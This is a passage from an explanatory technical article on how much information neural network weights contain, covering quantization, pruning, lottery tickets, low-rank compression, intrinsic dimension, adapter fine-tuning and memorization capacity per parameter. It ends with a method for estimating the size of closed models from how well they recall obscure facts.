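| 50% sparse, 16-bit | 0.871 | 9.0 | 10.3 |
| 75% sparse, 16-bit | 0.622 | 4.8 | 7.7 |
| Dense, 4-bit | 0.923 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Dense, 2-bit | 0.702 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Dense, 1-bit | 0.466 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

Frantar and colleagues didn't combine sparsity with rounding. If 4-bit rounding reduced the value of sparse weights by 8 percent, as it did for dense weights, a 75-percent-sparse 4-bit model would need about 3.2 bits per effective parameter. That would be competitive with dense 2-bit weights but no better.

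Combining pruning with quantization works in practice after long retraining. Sparse-Llama is a 2:4 version of Llama-3.1-8B retrained on 13 billion tokens. Qin found that with its remaining weights stored at 4 bits each, it solved 58 percent of 250 GSM8K problems, about as many as the dense model in BF16 (60 percent). Without retraining, the figure was 3 percent. About 3.1 bits per original weight are therefore enough for that test, but Qin didn't retrain a dense 3-bit model for comparison, so the result doesn't show that sparsity is the best use of those bits.

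He also retrained a 2:4 model himself, on 1 billion tokens. In BF16 it reached nearly the same perplexity as Sparse-Llama (8.19 versus 8.13) but solved only 30 percent of the problems, compared with 61 percent for Sparse-Llama. Perplexity therefore overstates how well a pruned model has recovered.

### The lottery ticket hypothesis

If a trained network works with a tenth of its weights, one might hope to train only that tenth. Sparse networks usually learn badly from a fresh random start, but Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found an exception:

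1. Give a network random starting weights and save a copy.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove a share of the weights, usually those closest to zero.
4. Reset the survivors to their saved starting values.
5. Train again with the removed weights fixed at zero, and repeat from step 3 until the network is small enough.

The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a dense, randomly initialized network contains a small subnetwork that can match the whole network's accuracy when trained alone from its original starting values, in no more training steps than the whole network takes. Such a subnetwork is called a winning ticket.

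In a network of 266,000 weights that recognized handwritten digits, winning tickets with 21 percent of the weights learned faster than the full network, and those with 3.6 percent still matched it. This depended on their starting values. Subnetworks that kept the same weights but started from new random values began to fall below the original accuracy when 21 percent of the weights remained, compared with 2.9 percent for the winning tickets. On small colour photographs, three larger networks stayed above their original accuracy with only about 2 percent of their weights.

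The procedure saves no training, because finding a ticket requires training the full network first. If each round removes a fifth of the remaining weights, it takes about 15 rounds to get down to 3.6 percent of the original weights.

It also became less reliable in larger networks. Frankle and Carbin's deeper networks needed a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start. Later researchers had to rewind the surviving weights to their values from early in training instead of their initial values, as Maene, Li and Moens recount in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (2021). With a more stable training method, Maene and colleagues could rewind large networks to their initial values. But their tickets appeared to retrain to the same region of solutions that the dense network had found, which suggests that the mask carries some information from the first training run. *Find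 A Winning Sign* (2025) describes a later variant, learning-rate rewinding, which keeps the trained weights and restarts only the learning-rate schedule.

### Learning only the mask

The strong version of the hypothesis drops the second round of training. It holds that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that performs well with its weights still at their random values. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for finding such subnetworks. Each weight gets a score, and the network runs with only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. Training uses the straight-through estimator to update the scores while the weights stay fixed.

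The study's best result on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, used a Wide ResNet-50 with 69 million random weights. All weights within a layer had the same size and differed only in sign. With a mask that kept 30 percent of the weights, the network classified 73.3 percent of the images correctly, the same as a fully trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights. The Wide ResNet-50 reached 78.1 percent when its weights were trained normally.

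A short program and a seed can regenerate the random weights, so everything this network learned is in its mask. A mask holds at most 1 bit per candidate weight, and because this one keeps only 30 percent of the weights, the limit is 0.88 bits, or 61 million bits in total. That is 2.8 bits for each weight of the equally accurate ResNet-34. Rounding the weights of a related network gives a similar figure. In tests by Kuzmin and colleagues, ResNet-18 scored 69.7 percent with its original weights and 68.9 percent with 3-bit weights.

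*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) proved the strong version of the hypothesis for ReLU networks with bounded weights. For any such target network and any error *ε*, a random network that is twice as deep and sufficiently wide very probably contains a subnetwork whose output stays within *ε* of the target's. The proof replaces each target weight with random weights that are close to it. If it takes *k* candidates to make a close enough match likely, the mask needs about log₂ *k* bits to identify the one to keep, about as many as it would take to write the weight down to the same precision.

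The random network in this proof has to be very wide. Later proofs make it narrower by adding several random weights together to approximate each target weight. Suppose the target is 0.37 and the candidates are 0.81, −0.52, 0.23, −0.14 and 0.66. The mask 01101 keeps the second, third and fifth, which add up to 0.37. Since *n* candidates have 2ⁿ subsets, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision. *Quantization vs Pruning* (2025) states that *m* random weights are enough to imitate a target network with about *m*/log₂(1/*ε*) weights. Each target weight therefore takes about log₂(1/*ε*) mask bits, up to a constant factor. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) extends the proof to transformers.

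These theorems show that good masks exist but not that they are easy to find. Malach and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm can always find the best mask. They also proved that removing whole neurons from a random network with one hidden layer is equivalent to training only the output layer, and is much weaker than removing individual weights.

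### Information in the removed weights

In a masked random network, the zeros are as informative as the weights that remain. Ramanujan and colleagues found that accuracy falls towards chance as the mask approaches keeping every weight, so the network's ability depends on which weights the mask removes. In a trained network, the positions of the removed weights also hold information. Recording which 6.7 million of AlexNet's 60 million weights survived pruning takes up to 30 million bits, or 4.5 bits per surviving weight.

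That figure is an upper limit on what the mask learned. If any random mask worked equally well, a seed could replace it and it would hold no learned information. Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, therefore count only the mutual information *I* between the mask *m* and the training data 𝒟. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, they define the effective number of parameters as

$$p_{\text{eff}} \approx \text{number of surviving weights} + I(m;\mathcal{D})$$

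They proved that a network needs a large *p*_eff to fit noisy data with a smooth function, one whose output changes little when its input does. Two networks with the same number of surviving weights can therefore differ in capacity if only one mask depends on the data. The theorem doesn't quantify the information in a particular mask or directly cover the perplexity of language models.

The remaining weights may also have to compensate for the removed ones. When Randrianantenaina and colleagues pruned Llama-2-7B to 90 percent sparsity in stages without training any of the remaining weights, its perplexity was 463. Training a small share of them between stages lowered it to 21. So the removed weights had contributed to the model's predictions, and training the remaining weights recovered part of that contribution.

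The number of weights left after pruning also doesn't measure how many weights training needed. Kumar, Luo and Sellke cite earlier tests in which popular methods for choosing a mask before training barely beat random pruning and did clearly worse than simple pruning after training. The same methods worked better the longer the full network had trained before they were applied.

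## Low-rank structure and intrinsic dimension

Some redundancy in a weight matrix is visible only when one compares whole rows. In the matrix with rows (1, 2, 3), (2, 4, 6) and (3, 6, 9), every row is a multiple of the first, so one row and three multipliers can replace all nine entries. This matrix has rank 1. A matrix of rank *k* is a sum of *k* rank-1 matrices, and it equals the product of a matrix with *k* columns and a matrix with *k* rows.

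### Two thin matrices in place of one

If a weight matrix *W* has *m* rows and *n* columns, a rank-*k* approximation is

$$W \approx CB, \qquad C \text{ is } m \times k, \qquad B \text{ is } k \times n$$

and the two factors have *k*(*m* + *n*) entries in total. A 4096 × 4096 matrix has 16.8 million entries. At rank 1024 the factors have 8.4 million, and at rank 2048 they have 16.8 million again, so nothing is saved above that. As Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dobi-SVD*, a square matrix has to lose half its rank before the file shrinks at all.

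The standard way to find the factors is singular value decomposition (SVD). It writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 patterns, each multiplied by a singular value that gives its strength. Keeping the *k* strongest patterns gives the rank-*k* matrix with the smallest squared error, and that error is the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values.

SVD therefore works well when the singular values fall quickly. In language models they fall slowly, according to *TwinQuant* (2026), and *SMoA* (2026) describes pretrained weight matrices as numerically close to full rank. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compares the singular values of weight matrices with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which gives the distribution of singular values for a large matrix of independent random numbers. The singular values of query matrices, which help determine which earlier words a transformer uses, differ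 more from this distribution than those of attention-output matrices do.

The same law implies that low-rank approximation compresses weights without a pattern poorly. For a random 4096 × 4096 matrix, the best rank-1024 approximation has a squared error of about 38 percent of the matrix's sum of squares. Storing its factors at 16 bits per entry takes 8 bits per original weight. An ideal code for Gaussian weights has an error of 25 percent using 1 bit per weight.

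Real matrices have more structure, but 16-bit low-rank factors still use storage poorly. *BiLoCo* (2026) compares two approximations that take the same amount of storage, using matrices from Qwen3-4B. A rank-32 approximation in BF16 captured 26 to 29 percent of a matrix's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). A rank-512 approximation with one-bit factors captured 47 to 53 percent.

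### Weighting by the inputs

Plain SVD badly damages language models. In *SVD-LLM*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used it to remove 20 percent of LLaMA-7B's parameters, which raised WikiText-2 perplexity from 5.68 to 20,061. The damage was smaller in larger models, but perplexity still reached 11.27 in the 65-billion-parameter version.

Like magnitude pruning, plain SVD ignores the inputs. Suppose one neuron multiplies the first input by 1 and another multiplies the second input by 0.5. The singular values are 1 and 0.5, so truncating to rank 1 sets the second neuron's weight to zero. If the first input is usually near 1 and the second near 10, this causes a squared output error of about 25, while zeroing the first neuron's weight instead would cause an error of about 1.

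*ASVD* (2023) scales each column by the typical size of its input, applies SVD, and then reverses the scaling. On LLaMA-7B with 20 percent of the weights removed, it lowered the perplexity to 11.14. But it treats the inputs as unrelated, so dropping a smaller singular value can still cause more error than dropping a larger one. In an example from Wang, Zheng and colleagues, dropping a singular value of 0.1 caused an error of 1.1, while dropping one of 0.9 caused an error of 0.7.

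Their own method, SVD-LLM, uses the full matrix of input statistics *H*, as GPTQ does. It finds a matrix *S* with *SS*ᵀ = *H*, applies SVD to *WS*, drops the smallest singular values and multiplies the result by *S*⁻¹. The error in the layer's output is then exactly the sum of the squares of the dropped values:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert (W-\hat W)x\rVert^2 = \lVert (W-\hat W)S\rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i>k}\sigma_i(WS)^2$$

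This brought the perplexity down to 7.94.

Thoma, Groezinger and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search*, also weight each layer's outputs by their effect on the loss, and they give different layers different ranks. Their program compresses one layer at a time and measures the KL divergence of the model's predictions. It then adds a penalty for early layers, because errors there grow through later layers. For Llama-3-8B compressed to 60 percent of its parameters, choosing the ranks this way lowered the perplexity from 33.97 to 16.08.

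### Results by compression ratio

The table shows Thoma and colleagues' results for perplexity on WikiText-2 and C4, and for average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 33 percent.

| Parameters kept | Bits per original weight | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 | 6.14 / 9.47 / 63.3% | 9.71 / 15.52 / 62.0% |
| 90% | 14.4 | 6.51 / 10.90 / 61.8% | 9.81 / 15.98 / 62.6% |
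| 80% | 12.8 | 8.04 / 16.91 / 56.8% | 10.28 / 17.93 / 59.0% |
| 70% | 11.2 | 10.71 / 33.70 / 49.9% | 11.67 / 28.05 / 53.3% |
| 60% | 9.6 | 16.08 / 63.83 / 44.2% | 15.07 / 54.39 / 45.6% |

The damage is larger on C4 because the calibration text came from WikiText-2. Lossless compression stores BF16 weights in about 10.6 bits each, so the badly damaged 70 percent version takes more space than the losslessly compressed original, unless its factors are compressed the same way.

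Independent tests are less favourable. *LowRankArena* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five earlier methods under the same conditions, without retraining. With 80 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's parameters kept, the best method, MoDeGPT, lowered average accuracy on seven tests from 71.6 to 59.0 percent. With 60 percent kept, MoDeGPT scored 50.4 percent and the other four scored between 35 and 40 percent, close to the score of about 36 percent from guessing. *AA-SVD* (2026) also reports that SVD-LLM collapses on Llama 3 models at this size, and describes a successor that does not.

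The ranking of the methods also varied between models. With 80 percent of the parameters, ASVD came second on the first Llama model, last on Llama-3.1-8B and first on Qwen3-8B. Low rank had no clear advantage over structured pruning. With 60 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's parameters, MoDeGPT had a C4 perplexity of 51.8, compared with 34.9 for LLM-Pruner, a pruning method.

### Low rank and rounding at equal size

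Rounding weights works far better than low-rank factorization at a similar number of bits. Wang, Zheng and colleagues report a perplexity of 6.21 for LLaMA-7B rounded to 4 bits with GPTQ. SVD-LLM with 30 percent of the parameters takes 4.8 bits per original weight and has a perplexity of 185. With 20 percent, or 3.2 bits, the perplexity is 819. Further training lowers the SVD-LLM perplexities only to 28 and 33, respectively.

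Some published low-rank results look better because they include rounding. Dobi-SVD includes a remapping step that, for a square matrix, amounts to storing both factors in 8 bits, so twice the rank fits in the same file. At 40 percent of the original size, LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of 9.95 with remapping and 46.18 without it. Ordinary rounding still did better in a comparison on Llama-2-7B by Wang, Ke and colleagues, where the 6.8-gigabyte Dobi-SVD file had a perplexity of 9.47, compared with 5.87 for a 6.3-gigabyte 8-bit file and 6.97 for a 3.1-gigabyte 4-bit file.

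Combining low-rank factorization with quantization can help a little. SVD-LLM followed by 4-bit GPTQ gave LLaMA-7B a perplexity of 13.29 in 2.1 gigabytes, compared with 16.28 in 2.8 gigabytes for 3-bit GPTQ. But plain GPTQ is weak at 3 bits, and newer methods lose much less performance. Yao and Gultepe (2026) found in *SPQ* that SVD did the least harm in attention layers, but using it there on top of 8-bit quantization reduced the Llama-2-7B file only from 7.21 to 7.10 gigabytes.

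Low-rank compression gives a much looser upper limit on the information in pretrained weights than rounding does. Failing to compress a weight matrix this way doesn't prove that all its directions hold information, because a full-rank matrix can have a very short description. For example, the identity matrix has full rank but is completely described by its size and the rule "ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere".

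Rank also describes each matrix separately, so it misses structure that spans the whole network. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) reports that training moved small networks along only a few directions in the space of all their parameters, although the change within each matrix was close to full rank. Keeping the top 50 patterns in each matrix preserved about 88 percent of the squared change but left accuracy at chance. Accuracy began to recover only with 80 to 100 patterns.

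### Intrinsic dimension

To count directions in the space of all parameters, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, trained networks that could move in only a few of them. If a network has *D* parameters, its weights are

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

where *θ*₀ is the random starting point, *P* is a fixed random matrix with *D* rows and *d* columns, and *z* is a list of *d* numbers. Training changes only *z*. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest *d* at which the network reaches 90 percent of the performance of normal training.

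"Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes" introduces the concept with an example of 1,000 parameters in ten groups of 100. The only requirement is that the first group sums to 1, the second to 2, and so on. These ten conditions give an intrinsic dimension of 10 and leave the other 990 dimensions free.

| Task | Network | Parameters | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
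| Handwritten digits | Convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| ImageNet | Convolutional | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 |
| Digits with random labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |

Across 20 fully connected networks trained to classify digits, the parameter count varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33.

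Because *θ*₀ and *P* come from random seeds, the seeds and the 750 trained numbers are enough to rebuild the first network in the table. They take 3.2 kilobytes, compared with 793 for the full set of weights. This is a simple case of a small program generating a large set of weights, and it gives an upper limit on the network's description length.

The limit can be very loose. The 50,000 random labels, each one of ten digits, contain at most 166,000 bits, while 190,000 32-bit numbers take 6.1 million, about 37 times as much. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) reports that pruned and retrained networks often reach a low loss with fewer parameters than a random subspace needs, although a pruned network also needs a mask.

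Li and colleagues chose the 90 percent threshold partly because the dimension needed to match full performance varied widely and could approach the parameter count. On the digits, 90 percent is far below what a good network achieves.

### Fine-tuning with a few hundred numbers

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a pretrained model to a particular task. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the same method to fine-tuning in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, but used pretrained weights for *θ*₀ instead of random ones.

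RoBERTa-Large, a language model with about 355 million parameters, needed only 207 trained numbers to reach 90 percent of full fine-tuning performance on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. It needed 774 on QQP, a similar test with pairs of questions. BERT-Base, a smaller and older model, needed 1,608 on MRPC and 8,030 on QQP. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and measured this count, called the intrinsic dimension, on six tasks during pretraining. It fell steadily. Among fully pretrained models, larger ones generally had a lower intrinsic dimension.

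Engineers usually fine-tune models with limited computing resources using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps a pretrained matrix *W* fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it, giving *W* + *AB*. The added product *AB*, called an adapter, has low rank, while *W* keeps its full rank. *Tina* (2025) describes using LoRA with reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason. In this training, the model writes answers and a program rewards the good ones.

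Even a rank-1 LoRA adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama has about 3 million parameters. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, a method for making far smaller adapters. It takes the strongest singular directions of each pretrained matrix and mixes them using fixed random matrices and a short list of trained numbers. Many layers can share one list.

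With 13 trained numbers, or 26 bytes, reinforcement learning raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K from 76 to 91 percent. With 120 numbers it reached 95 percent. Part of the gain may reflect the test conditions, since another table in the same paper gives the untrained model 88.2 percent. That table also covers harder maths tests, where the improvement is clearer:

| Trained numbers | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | Average of six maths tests |
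|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

So 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the average improvement from full training, and 196 gave 87 percent of it.

Training on written solutions worked much less well with so few numbers. It raised GSM8K accuracy from the 76 percent baseline to 83 percent with 13 numbers and 84 percent with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitating a solution makes a model learn every detail, relevant or not, while a right-or-wrong reward gives at most one bit per answer, only about whether the answer is correct.

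They also suggest that the model already had the knowledge to solve the problems and mainly needed to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers, which fits this explanation. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, possibly because Qwen's pretraining included similar problems. All the tests were in mathematics, so tasks that require new knowledge may need much larger updates.

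### A small update to a large model

A low intrinsic dimension for fine-tuning means that the change is small when the receiver already has the pretrained model. If *L* is a description length, then, apart from a short program that combines the parts,

$$L(\text{fine-tuned model}) \le L(\text{pretrained model}) + L(\text{update} \mid \text{pretrained model})$$

For the 13-number adapter, the last term is 208 bits (26 bytes) plus the code and seeds for TinyLoRA. The pretrained model takes 122 billion bits in BF16, or about 30 billion at 4 bits per weight. Nobody could rebuild the model from the 26 bytes alone, and even the directions in which they change the weights come from the pretrained matrices.

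Suppose a model can write in English or French, and one number selects the language. Changing that number takes a single bit and raises the model's score on a French test from zero to a good score, but the model's knowledge of French takes more than one bit.

Aghajanyan and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning RoBERTa falls as pretraining continues. This makes sense if the intrinsic dimension measures how much the task requires beyond what the model has already learned. The trend also rules out treating it as the information content of the whole model, because RoBERTa would then have contained less information the more text it had learned from.

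An estimate for a whole model has to start from random weights, as Li and colleagues' experiments did. Their small digit-recognition networks needed less than 1 percent as many trained numbers as they had parameters, while their ImageNet network, which had the hardest task, needed more than 40 percent.

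## How many bits a parameter can memorize

Rounding, pruning and low-rank factorization are ways to test how many bits a finished network can lose. In capacity experiments, researchers instead train a network on larger and larger sets of random data until it can't learn any more, then divide the number of bits it has learned by its number of parameters. Most results for language models are between 2 and 4 bits per parameter, far less than the 16 bits that BF16 uses.

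The data must be random because a network can compress anything with a pattern. To reproduce a million alternating 0s and 1s, it only needs to store the rule. A million coin flips follow no rule, and no code can store them in fewer than a million bits on average, so a network that reproduces them must hold a million bits in its weights.

### Perceptrons and recurrent networks

The oldest capacity result is for the perceptron, a single neuron that multiplies its *N* inputs by *N* weights, adds up the products and outputs one of two labels, depending on whether the sum is positive or negative. Suppose it has to learn *m* random points whose labels come from coin flips. There are 2ᵐ ways to label the points. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many of these labellings a perceptron can reproduce:

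$$C(m,N) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{m-1}{k}$$

With two weights and four points, this gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 labellings. The share is exactly half whenever *m* = 2*N*. In large perceptrons, it drops sharply from nearly all labellings to nearly none as *m* passes 2*N*, so *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) gives the capacity as 2*N* points. Each label is one bit, so the capacity is 2 bits per weight.

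Elizabeth Gardner reached the same figure in 1988 by another method, which *On the capacity of neural networks* (2022) outlines. She calculated what fraction of all possible weight settings gets every label right. That fraction shrinks as the number of points grows, and the perceptron is at capacity when the fraction reaches zero. These calculations use weights that are real numbers with unlimited digits, so the limit of 2 bits comes from what a perceptron can compute, and storing its weights more precisely wouldn't raise it.

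Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, ran a similar test on recurrent networks, which process an input over several time steps and feed their own state back in at each one. They trained the networks to match random inputs with random one-bit labels. If a network gets a share *p* of *b* labels right, it has stored

$$I = b\,\bigl[1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\bigr]$$

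bits. A network that gets 90 percent of 1,000 labels right has stored 531 bits, and one that gets half of them right has stored nothing, because guessing would do as well. A tuning program adjusted the number of labels along with the training settings, often over more than a thousand runs, to make *I* as large as possible. The best results were between 3 and 6 bits per parameter, with an average of about 5. Capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and the design of the network made little difference.

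### Facts about invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a language model can store. They invented people and gave each one a random gender, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, then wrote their biographies in ordinary English. There are 2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 possible combinations of these attributes, so one person's attributes contain log₂(2.1 × 10¹⁴), or 47.6 bits.

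Names also carry information. Allen-Zhu and Li drew them from 160 million possible names, so a set of a million people adds log₂(160), or about 7.3 bits, for each person. A model that has learned all million people therefore holds about 55 million bits. If it has learned them only partly, the formula subtracts its remaining uncertainty. For *n* people and *N* parameters,

$$\text{bits per parameter} = \frac{n}{N}\left[\log_2 A - L_{\text{name}} + \log_2 S - L_{\text{attributes}}\right]$$

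where *A* is the number of possible names, *S* the number of attribute combinations, and the two *L* terms are the model's average losses on names and attributes, in bits. A model that gives the right university a probability of one half, for example, loses 1 bit of the 8.2 bits in that fact. The loss on the other words in the sentence doesn't count.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 1 million to 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, usually in different wordings, the best models of every size stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. When holding all the facts required at most 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned nearly all of them. With only 100 appearances per fact, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. The models could also use the facts they stored: after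 learning to answer questions about half of the people described, they could answer the same questions about most of the others.

The model's design had little effect on capacity when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, even when Allen-Zhu and Li removed the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and make up a large share of a transformer. The training text mattered more. When seven-eighths of it described other random people, who appeared too rarely for the model to learn them, capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker before the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two.

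They also rounded the trained models' weights with GPTQ. At 8 bits per weight, the models still held 2 bits of facts per parameter, a quarter of the storage space. At 4 bits, they held only 0.7. A 4-bit weight has room for 2 bits of facts, so the rounding method caused this loss, not a lack of space.

### Random sequences

In *How much can language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-style models on sequences of random tokens instead of English text. They divide the information a model holds about its training data into two parts. Generalization is information about the process that generates the data, such as the rules of a language. Unintended memorization is information about the particular examples in the training set. A model that completes "17 × 6 =" correctly may have memorized that line or learned to multiply, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

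Their measure compares two code lengths. Let *Q*(*x*) be the probability that the generating process gives to a sequence *x*, and *p*(*x*) the probability that the trained model gives to it. The number of memorized bits is

$$m(x) = \max\bigl(0,\; -\log_2 Q(x) + \log_2 p(x)\bigr)$$

Nobody knows *Q* for ordinary text, but we know it exactly for random tokens. A sequence of 64 tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048 contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If the trained model can encode the sequence in 200 bits, it has memorized the other 504. Random tokens have no rules to learn, so all 504 bits are unintended memorization.

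As the training set grows, the total number of memorized bits rises and then levels off at the model's capacity, which Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues found to be about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training in 32-bit precision instead of 16-bit doubled the storage but raised the capacity only 9 percent, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so almost all of the additional 16 bits held no retrievable data.

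For a model with 8 billion parameters, the two headline figures give:

| | 2 bits per parameter | 3.6 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity in bits | 16 billion | 28.8 billion |
| Capacity in bytes | 2 gigabytes | 3.6 gigabytes |
| Share of a 16-gigabyte BF16 file | 12.5% | 22.5% |

At 2 bits per parameter, the model could hold the attributes of about 336 million invented people. At 3.6 bits, it could hold about 2.6 billion random tokens from the 2,048-word vocabulary. Both figures are extrapolations from experiments on smaller models. If such a model trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, it could memorize only 0.002 bits per token even at 3.6 bits per parameter, so it could store at most a tiny part of the text word for word.

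### Why the figures differ

Two more studies widen the range of results. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could learn a set of random facts without mistakes. The facts had the form "Paris, capital of, France", but with random answers. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) applied the code-length measure to two-layer transformers that had to learn one random label for each four-token input.

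| Network | Random data | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | One-bit labels | 2 |
| Recurrent networks | One-bit labels | 3 to 6 |
| GPT-2-style models | Biographies | 2.0 to 2.3 |
| GPT-style models | Token sequences | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| One-layer transformers | Three-part facts, perfect recall | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Two-layer transformers | One label per input | 0.785 |

Part of the difference between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter probably comes from the task. A model that learns biographies has to connect a name with its attributes across many different wordings. It also uses some of its weights for the English sentences, which are left out of the count, while every token of a random sequence is included.

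The estimate also depends on the scoring rule. If a model raises the probability of the right token from 1 in 2,048 to 1 in 4, it has memorized 9 of the 11 bits under the code-length measure. Basareh and colleagues counted a fact only if the right answer was the model's most likely one, and counted a training set only if the model got every fact right. But Allen-Zhu and Li gave credit for partial knowledge, as in the code-length measure, so scoring doesn't explain why their figure is lower.

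Training length can change the result by a factor of two, as the biography experiments showed. Song and Ye found that the number of passes needed to memorize a dataset grows exponentially with the share of the model's capacity that the dataset fills. Their fitted formula gives about 37 passes to fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 to fill half. Insufficient training may therefore lower many published figures, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Basareh and colleagues showed their models each fact up to 40,000 times and still got about 2 bits per parameter. None of these studies trained the same models on both biographies and random sequences, so it isn't clear how much each cause contributes.

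Basareh and colleagues' results also depend on which parameters one counts. Their largest set had 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, or about 700,000 bits. The smallest model that learned it had about 320,000 parameters, all but 4,617 of them in the embedding table, which has one row for each entity or relation. That is 2.2 bits per parameter, or about 150 if the table is left out. Basareh and colleagues emphasize that the rest of the network grows much more slowly than the number of facts, which is useful for designing models. But this doesn't mean that a parameter can hold 150 bits, because the facts are partly stored in the table.

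Basareh and colleagues cite a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that a transformer can memorize *N* facts with only about √*N* parameters. This is compatible with these measurements because the parameters' precision has to grow with the data. Even if each fact contains just one bit, the parameters must hold about √*N* bits each. A network with 16-bit weights can store at most 16 bits per parameter, and the lower figures in the experiments show how much of this space the training method could fill.

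### The capacity of adapters

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how much a network can memorize when most of its weights are frozen. They attached LoRA adapters to a 2.2-million-parameter language model, trained only the adapters on random sequences, and compared the results with those from training all the weights. The table gives bits per trained parameter after a short and a long training run.

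| What they trained | Trained parameters | 16,000 steps | 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.95 |
| Rank-16 adapter, all layers | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.40 |
| Rank-5 adapter, feed-forward layers | 38,000 | 2.61 | 3.06 |
| Rank-8 adapter, attention layers | 37,000 | 1.35 | 2.03 |
| Rank-1 adapter, all layers | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.39 |

The result for the whole model is close to the 3.83 bits per parameter that Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues found with 32-bit training. Adapters stored less per parameter, and an adapter's position mattered as well as its size. For every model, measured memorization of unseen random sequences was below 0.25 bits out of 704, which confirms that the stored bits were specific to the training data. Tan and colleagues estimate that a typical 40-million-parameter adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 10 megabytes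 of random data.

They also attached the rank-16 adapter to a network with random weights. It stored only 0.71 bits per parameter at first, because the random network's outputs were too small to give any token a high probability. With one additional trained number to scale up the outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, slightly more than the 2.96 it stored on a pretrained model with the same change. Pretraining therefore doesn't create more room for random data.

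### Estimating the size of closed models

Many AI companies don't publish their models' parameter counts. If facts take up space in the weights, a model's knowledge of obscure facts should roughly indicate its size. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 questions about facts ranging from the well-known to the research fields of little-cited computer scientists, and removed 89 that were ambiguous or wrong. He tested 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. He used this relationship to estimate the size of closed models from their scores.

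When Li left out one open model at a time and estimated its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.48. The estimate was within a factor of two for 72 percent of the models, but one 70-billion-parameter model was estimated at about 490 billion. The 90 percent range extends a factor of 3.2 in each direction, so the estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Estimates above 1 trillion are even less certain, because only two open models of that size were available to calibrate them.

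The method's estimates depend on how often a model refuses to answer as well as on what it has learned. It estimated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 892 billion parameters and the later Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals and treats such estimates as lower limits.

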